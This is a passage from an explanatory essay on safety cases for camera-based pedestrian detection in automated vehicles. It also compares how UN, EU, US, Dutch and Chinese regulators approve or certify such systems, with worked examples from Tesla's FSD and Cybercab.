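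The calibration premise is harder to invalidate. At 6 m, an error of half a degree shifts the pedestrian's estimated position by 5 cm, and even 5° shifts it by only about half a metre. For their own system, Abbaspour and colleagues propose a check every ten minutes with a limit of 2 pixels, or about 0.1° for a nuScenes front camera. That limit is far stricter than this argument needs, but the interval may be too long. If the car brushes a bin and knocks the side camera well out of line, it could make several turns before the next check.

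Consecutive images are almost identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image because of their pose may also miss them in the next nine. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 20% of images and the misses were independent, the chance of missing ten particular images in a row would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. Because the misses may be related, the real chance could be far higher, and the only strong evidence is the measured length of real gaps in detection.

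The number of crossings the developer needs depends on the acceptance criterion. Suppose the criterion allows one collision of this kind in 10 million hours, and the car meets a pedestrian in this situation once in 100 hours. If every longer loss led to a collision, at most one crossing in 100,000 could include a longer loss. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 crossings without a longer loss, which would require 30 million hours of driving if the developer waited for the situation to arise.

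Crossings in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement also test the handoff and are far more common. At 20 an hour per car, a fleet of 100 cars would collect 300,000 in 150 hours. The developer would then have to show that these harmless crossings are representative of the dangerous ones, even though in those the car is turning and the pedestrian is walking into its path. Rare groups are also still a problem. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the collection would include about 300 crossings by wheelchair users, enough to support a loss rate of only 1 in 100 for them.

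**Tracking.** A tracker such as MUTR3D keeps moving an undetected object at its predicted speed. If a pedestrian stops or turns back while undetected, the tracker can meet the half-second limit and still put the pedestrian in the wrong place. The developer should therefore define "lost" by position, for example as having no track within half a metre of the real person. Two losses of 0.4 s separated by a single detection would also meet the limit, although the software would hardly have time to confirm the pedestrian between them. The timer should therefore run until the system has confirmed the pedestrian again.

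**Training data.** An inventory lists only the categories its authors thought of. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody can specify an ODD down to the appearance of every object, and that the world changes after the developer has collected the data. They give the example of electric scooters, whose riders an older detector would generally classify as pedestrians. If a detector loses a person walking at 1.5 m/s for half a second, the person moves 0.75 m. A scooter at 20 km/h moves 2.8 m in that time and may be much closer to the car when the detector finds it again.

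Fleet monitoring may miss the worst tracking failures. Software can count a tracking loss when one track ends and another starts nearby, but if the pedestrian never reappears in the scene model, the record looks the same as if the person had walked away. A vehicle can also slow down for a poor view only if it recognises that the view is poor, and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla has raised doubts about one system's ability to recognise this.

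The calculation may not hold if the road is slippery or the planner responds badly to the loss. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the tolerable loss falls to 0.33 s. If the planner treats the road as clear because the pedestrian is missing from its input, and the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, it needs 5.3 m to stop and has only 4 m.

Detection is the weakest of the six premises because it needs the most data and depends on harmless crossings being representative. The safety case could rely on it less if the planner made the car brake whenever a pedestrian near its path disappeared from the scene model and the cameras hadn't confirmed that the space was empty. From 10 km/h the car would stop within about 2.4 m, even if it took half a second to start braking. But the car would also brake needlessly each time the tracker lost someone on the pavement, and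 the rule wouldn't protect a pedestrian whom the car never detected.

### Objections to safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the car, which makes them prone to confirmation bias. They may look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. For example, they could stop at the one-in-10-million figure above. They may also explain away bad results. Troubitsyna and colleagues discuss developers who expand driverless operation based on miles driven without a crash. A single crash undermines those statistics, so a manufacturer may argue that it was extremely rare, that the car wasn't at fault, or that the next software version has fixed the problem.

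The independent assessor that UL 4600 requires is only a partial safeguard. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor can belong to the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while the development team's own experts assess the technical substance. It would help more if the developer wrote down in advance which result would refute the claim, such as one loss of more than half a second in the 300,000 crossings, and had someone outside the team look for it.

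Another objection is that a long, orderly document can hide a gap because it looks finished. Balu and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. They had the language model GPT-3.5 write safety requirements for Apollo, a publicly documented driving system. The requirements it wrote without access to the documentation scored about as close to the experts' versions as those it wrote with access. The same model did the scoring, so the result is weak, but it suggests that a plausible requirement is poor evidence that its author has studied the system.

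Defenders can reply that an explicit argument makes gaps easier to find. A reader can notice that the pedestrian example covers only "detected" pedestrians, which would be much harder to spot in test reports. How to combine doubts about the premises is less clear. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six premises and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is only 74%. Troubitsyna and colleagues list combining confidence across a safety case among the unsolved problems, along with the lack of a standard structure. They suggest treating the case as a first estimate and updating it with events from the road, such as crashes or failures of individual premises.

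The most serious objection concerns learned functions. Conventional hardware follows physical laws and conventional software follows logical ones, so engineers know what to control and test. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that no comparable theory exists for learned models, which for now limits these models to functions whose failure people will accept. Pedestrian detection for a driverless taxi is hard to put in that category. ISO/PAS 8800, published eight months after the seminar, gives developers a more systematic way to deal with data and models, but it doesn't provide the missing theory.

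Developers often respond by surrounding the learned part with simpler checks, like the braking rule in the worked example. These checks can restrict the car too much, and someone has to decide what happens when a check and the network disagree. Developers can also refine the requirements as they find failures, but they then have to revisit part of the safety argument each time they retrain the network. In the worked example, a retrained network would need new evidence for detection and tracking, but the camera drawings would still be valid.

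## What regulators require and what approval means

Countries differ on whether anyone outside the company has to check a safety case before the cars go on sale. In the European Union and other places that use type approval, an authority has to approve a vehicle type first. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and the regulator can intervene later. Neither system specifies in much detail what a developer's cameras have to detect.

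### Approval by an authority, certification by the maker

Under type approval, the manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles to a national approval authority. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, checks them against the regulations and issues a certificate that covers every car of that type. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the process in each country.

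Under US law, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA writes the standards, tests some cars after they go on sale, and can seek a recall if a car violates a standard or has a safety defect. Its power over defects matters most for perception, because no federal standard sets a minimum for what an ADS must detect. The nearest equivalents are rules for cars with drivers. One specifies the area behind the car that a reversing camera must show, and another, the automatic-braking rule, includes tests with the child dummy.

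Suppose a new driverless car often loses pedestrians as they pass from the front camera's view to a side camera's.

| | Type approval | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the car may go on sale | The approval authority | The manufacturer |
| What the rules require of an ADS's perception | Evidence that it is adequate for the ODD | Nothing specific at federal level |
| Where the authority might discover the problem | The safety case, tests before approval, later reports | Crash reports, complaints, its own tests of cars already on sale |
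| What the authority could do | Refuse or withdraw approval | Investigate a defect and seek a recall |

US states can add conditions of their own, as California did with the driverless permits it suspended after the Cruise crash.

Type approval lets an authority find a problem before anyone gets hurt, but only if its staff know where to look. If they miss it, mutual recognition can carry the problem into other countries. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, Switzerland asked whether the new UN rules' competence requirements for authorities would also cover those that only accept another country's approval. The UK representative answered that they would cover only the authority that grants it. A country may therefore have driverless cars on its roads whose perception only a foreign authority has assessed.

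### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, in two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is a common text for countries to write into their own law, including countries where manufacturers certify their own cars.

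UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, prove that its test environments are credible, and show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also monitor and report on the cars' performance in service. Each car must record safety-relevant data.

An audit of the safety management system examines the company more than the car. An auditor might ask who receives a report that the system lost track of a pedestrian, how soon that person has to act, and whether the report reaches the engineers who choose the training images. Good answers suggest that the company will correct such errors, but they aren't evidence of how often the errors occur.

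That evidence belongs in the safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (by the law firm Sidley, 2026) calls the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR. The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The authority judges whether the test environments are suitable and may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. A developer that relies on simulated images should therefore expect the authority to ask whether those images are consistent where the cameras' views overlap.

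According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. In the example of the pedestrian who moves from one camera's view to another, the developer itself would have to propose and defend the half-second limit, and the authority would have to decide whether it was strict enough.

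The rules don't always make clear how the authority should do this. Some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement, according to a British paper of September 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the drafting group is continuing its work, with at least two rounds of amendments planned and final drafts due by January 2029.

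### When each rule takes effect

News reports in June gave conflicting dates for the rules' entry into force. UN News expected it in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. For Regulation No. 185, the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period.

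GTR 26 has been in the UN's registry since 24 June 2026. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But the regulation doesn't bind any manufacturer until a country puts the text into its own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its standards "in the coming years".

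| Rule | Covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GTR 26 | ADS | Registered 24 June 2026, binding only through national law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | ADS | End of January 2027, unless too many countries object |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | ADS in fully automated vehicles | In force, last consolidated 24 March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Driver assistance | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | ADS at Levels 3 and 4 | New types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |

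### As safe as which driver?

Under the UN rules, an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Nobody can test a car against that standard directly. An accompanying guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently. It adds no obligations, according to the summary of a May draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

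GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal for the guidance, which treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They could use a model of a reference driver, compare the car's behaviour with good driving, or combine the two. No approach would count as better than another.

The choice of reference driver can change the verdict. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo compared its car with a fully attentive driver, whereas Koopman wanted it compared with one who had already slowed down for the school. Both drivers are competent in some sense, but only Koopman's allows for what the parked vehicles might hide. If an authority accepts a reference driver without asking how fast that driver approaches the hazard, it leaves out much of what protects a hidden pedestrian.

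The standard also depends on who counts as a road user. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. The experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, but some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the decision. A camera system that must detect dogs and deer needs different training and test data from one that only has to avoid people.

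### Does glare count as a failure?

Regulation No. 185 has a requirement on "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". In proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the three words have no separate meanings and together cover any failure of the system's capability to drive within its ODD. The proposal mentions warning signals from other systems, faults that a driver would notice without a warning, and faults in the ADS itself.

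A camera with a broken cable clearly fits the definition, but one dazzled by low sun is harder to classify. If the ODD includes clear evenings, glare reduces the car's capability within it, so the broad definition seems to apply. But all the listed examples are faults or warnings of faults, and a dazzled camera isn't broken. A manufacturer could reasonably treat glare as a matter for the safety case instead. It has to deal with glare either way, but it is more likely to build a way to detect it while the car is driving if it classes glare as a failure.

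Wording also affects what manufacturers report. An earlier version of the guidance gave "failure in an actuator used by the ADS" as an example of a reportable failure. Actuators are parts such as brakes and steering motors, so the phrase leaves out cameras. An August 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) replaces it with any hardware failure that compromises the ability to perform the whole driving task, and also refers to loss of redundancy. That wording would make it much harder for a manufacturer to argue that it needn't report a dead side camera.

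A car that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) has to stop. SAE International proposed guidance that would require every system to aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules, whether or not it has a human to fall back on, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The proposal corrected a suggestion that some systems could meet a lower standard.

### Reports from cars in service

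In-service reporting should catch problems that both the manufacturer and the authority missed. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to report systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements, or a single case if it reveals an unreasonable risk. If a perception system repeatedly lost pedestrians at the same view boundary, that pattern would be a good candidate for reporting.

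Noticing the pattern is difficult. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that might warn of danger before a crash. On a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, following distance and time to collision separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with scores of 0.883 and 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Both indicators require the other road user's position. If the software takes that position from its own scene model and has missed a pedestrian, it can't calculate the time to collision or distinguish the near miss from an empty road.

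A manufacturer could reduce this blind spot by checking a sample of recordings with a larger network that has more time to process each image, or by sending out a few cars with lidar. Reports from police, passengers and other drivers would also help. Authorities that receive only the car's own indicators should be suspicious of a low count of near misses.

### The EU's regulation on driverless vehicles

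The European Commission's 2022 regulation is more specific than the UN rules in several places, such as its emergency-braking condition. It also requires the ADS to diagnose its own faults and assess whether it can still drive. If it can't, it must stop the vehicle in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

Self-diagnosis can detect a failed camera, but not a working camera that is blinded by glare. The regulation partly compensates by requiring the system to recognise the limits of its ODD, but this helps only if those limits include poor visibility and the software can measure it.

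The safe stop itself needs perception. A vehicle travelling at 108 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² needs about 112 m to stop. If sun glare has cut its detection range to 40 m, that range covers little more than a third of the stopping distance when braking begins. Braking harder would shorten the distance but might surprise the driver behind. If the vehicle also has to cross a lane to reach the hard shoulder, it needs a working view to the side.

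Manufacturers also have to account for sensor wear. Camera lenses can grow cloudy and mounts can loosen, both slowly enough to pass a check that compares today's image with yesterday's. A new car that meets its requirements on the test track is weak evidence that the system will handle this wear. Better evidence would come from old cameras, or from a fleet whose workshop measures how far each camera has moved.

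The regulation gives an indicative figure for total risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. A thousand vehicles running ten hours a day would take about 2.7 years to accumulate that many hours. At an average of 25 mph, the figure corresponds to one death in 250 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used an American average of about one death in 92 million miles, so the European figure is stricter at that speed.

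The figure is not a pass mark, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. The figure also covers deaths from every cause, so a developer still has to decide how much of the total to allow for missed pedestrians. No test programme of realistic size can directly confirm that a system meets the figure.

### A small object beside a parked car

The Commission's 2026 amendment on automated parking includes something closer to a fixed perception test. Testers take the smallest object the system has to detect and place it at positions around the vehicle. They also use moving objects that emerge from behind an obstruction.

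Placing an object at different points around the car checks the coverage that drawings can only predict. The level camera in the earlier example cannot capture anything below 0.7 m at a distance of 2 m. It would miss a 50 cm object there, and the car would fail the test unless another camera or sensor covered the gap. The test would also reveal a blind wedge between two side cameras if testers put the object in it.

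A test with a stationary object can't reveal a failed handoff between cameras, and a system that reliably detects the object might miss a child sitting on the ground. Still, the rule is unusual in letting a tester fail a car for a gap between its cameras without first interpreting a safety case.

### Driver assistance and UN Regulation No. 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate rules for supervised systems, which provide sustained help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It allows a system to miss some conditions because the driver is supposed to notice them. A detector can therefore be lawful in a supervised car even if it would be unacceptable in a driverless taxi.

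On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) a provisional type approval, as the Finnish authority Traficom confirms. The system uses only cameras. The approval allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel if they stay attentive, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

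Press reports give different legal bases for the Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) names Regulation No. 171, whereas heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* names Article 39 of the EU's general approval rules, which lets a country approve technology that the harmonised rules don't yet cover. Both can apply, since an authority can use Regulation No. 171 where it fits and Article 39 for exemptions from the remaining rules. Under Article 39, the applicant must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing requirements would make it.

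### What the Dutch authority relied on

RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. The Next Web reports 1.6 million km of European driving and more than 400 requirements. In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW adds that it collected its own data and used data from recent Teslas without the system. Those cars could serve as a baseline, though a fair comparison would need similar roads, weather and drivers.

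Driving 1.6 million km is enough to find common problems but far too little to measure rare ones. Human drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths over that distance at the American death rate. If 2% of the driving was into low sun, that is 32,000 km, and having no failures over those kilometres would only show that failures in low sun happen less than about once in 11,000 km.

Approval therefore depends heavily on the track tests and the authority's own judgement, which outsiders can't examine in detail. Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't check how RDW tested for glare or fog, the conditions at the centre of NHTSA's investigation of the same product in the United States.

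Critics have also attacked the process. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that a committee meeting in private could extend hands-off driving to cities and rural roads across Europe based on one national approval. In June, RDW rejected claims that Tesla had given it misleading data. In October, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) described emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. Applicants often complain about cost and delay, and Tesla's complaints don't prove that RDW dropped a test it needed, but they do strengthen the case for publishing the test results.

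The approval also depends on drivers watching the road. Popa's article reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. These videos don't establish how common sleeping is, but a sleeping driver can't react to a pedestrian the system misses, so an authority has to assess the driver-facing camera as well as the road-facing ones.

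On 3 November, RDW approved a significant change at Tesla's request, cutting the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the maximum speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h. With the Commission's braking values, this shortens the stopping distance from about 41 m to 23 m, which makes far more difference to a child behind a van than most improvements in detection would.

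By October, seven EU countries had cleared Tesla's FSD (Supervised), according to Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?* Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### The Cybercab audit and US guidance

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab. Tesla had certified the car itself and had already added it to its robotaxi fleet. Under type approval, a regulator would have done this check before the car carried passengers.

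Regulators wrote many of the federal standards for cars with a driver's controls, which the Cybercab lacks. The audit can establish whether Tesla had good grounds to certify the car, but not whether eight or nine cameras are enough to drive it, because the standards don't cover that. A Cybercab could meet every standard and still fail to detect cyclists in low sun. For countries that use UN regulations, by contrast, the World Forum accompanied the ADS rules with amendments to about 90 existing regulations, so that those also apply to vehicles without a driver's controls.

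Federal guidance on driverless cars is voluntary, and NHTSA is rewriting it. In a notice of 31 July 2026, the agency asked for comments on which topics to cover, with a deadline of 31 July 2027 that it may extend. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including the safety case, safety management, behaviour after a crash, and verification and validation. None is specifically about sensors, though a chapter on system capabilities could include them. The agency plans to release drafts one chapter at a time.

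The list has much in common with GTR 26, which the United States helped to write and voted for. The US representative told the drafting committee in January 2026 that the country intended to publish the draft for public comment. If NHTSA later turned it into a federal standard, manufacturers would certify that they had a sound safety case. NHTSA would then have to enforce a standard that depends on judgement, although the US system is built around tests with clear results.

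### China's mandatory standard

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. If a Level 3 driver fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Level 4 systems must meet similar requirements.

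A car that has lost its right-hand view can't safely change lanes to the right. Without overlapping side coverage or another kind of sensor, it would have to stop in traffic, and its manufacturer would have to rely on the exception. Whether losing one camera counts as a severe failure could therefore affect how many cameras a car needs.

The Chinese industry ministry says the standard covers the core of GTR 26 and sets more detailed requirements for each level. The standard also adds unified test scenarios, according to the Chinese-language article *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) on the news site Qianlong. With these, an authority can compare two manufacturers' cars on the same task, which it can't do with two differently organised safety cases.

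### Processes or fixed tests

Supporters of process-based rules reasonably argue that no fixed list of tests can cover the situations a car will meet, and that manufacturers would tune their cars to the tests. A test written for today's camera layouts could also penalise a better layout. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA praised the UN rules for combining high levels of safety with flexibility for innovation.

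The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, calls the UN rules' demands on driving skill modest. The argument for fixed tests is that a manufacturer can write a persuasive safety case for a car that performs badly. For example, a car might stop detecting pedestrians within 10 m of its front corner. If the developer never checked that area, the safety case may not show the problem and an assessor would have to notice the omission, whereas a tester with a dummy could find the problem in a day.

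End-to-end networks strengthen this argument. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that such systems raise concerns about hidden decisions, results that testers can't reproduce, and accidents whose causes investigators can't trace. It proposed identifying the problems before considering specific requirements. An assessor may have no list of detected objects to inspect, but can still test on a track whether the car stops, whatever its design.

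Software updates are another point of disagreement. A UN document on AI in vehicles treats a retrained network as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would instead regulate AI through an audited management system, without AI tests for specific products or renewed approval of each updated model. Auditing a process once is far cheaper than reassessing every version. But an audit of the company wouldn't detect that a new version handles the boundaries between camera views worse than the old one, whereas repeating a short set of fixed tests on each version might.

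The EU's parking rules and the Chinese standard both combine the two approaches. The main disagreement is over how far authorities can judge a safety case on its merits. There is little evidence on this yet, because Regulation No. 185 isn't in force and no authority has granted an approval under it. A useful experiment could give several authorities the same safety case, with a known gap in camera coverage, and count how many find the gap.

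### What a certificate covers

An approval means that an authority examined a particular type of vehicle, using particular evidence, and found that it met the rules then in force. For an ADS, that includes a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable within the ODD. An approval doesn't measure how often the cameras miss someone. In June 2026 the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the UN rules themselves a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

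The certificate covers less for driver assistance. RDW states that a Tesla with the approved system is not self-driving. The approval doesn't show that the same cameras would be adequate without a driver, so Tesla couldn't use it to support a driverless Cybercab in Europe.

Under US self-certification, a manufacturer declares only that its car meets the federal standards. If those standards don't cover an ADS's perception, the declaration is not evidence of how good the cameras are.

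Regulators may one day approve an automated driving system separately from the car. Britain and its approval agency set out the idea in a paper in October 2026. A supplier could get one approval for its system and sell it to several manufacturers, who wouldn't each have to repeat the whole assessment. They warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear, and they propose validating the system in actual vehicles. This validation is essential for a multi-camera system, because the same software on a taller van, with the side cameras 20 cm further apart, has different blind regions from the ones the first authority examined.
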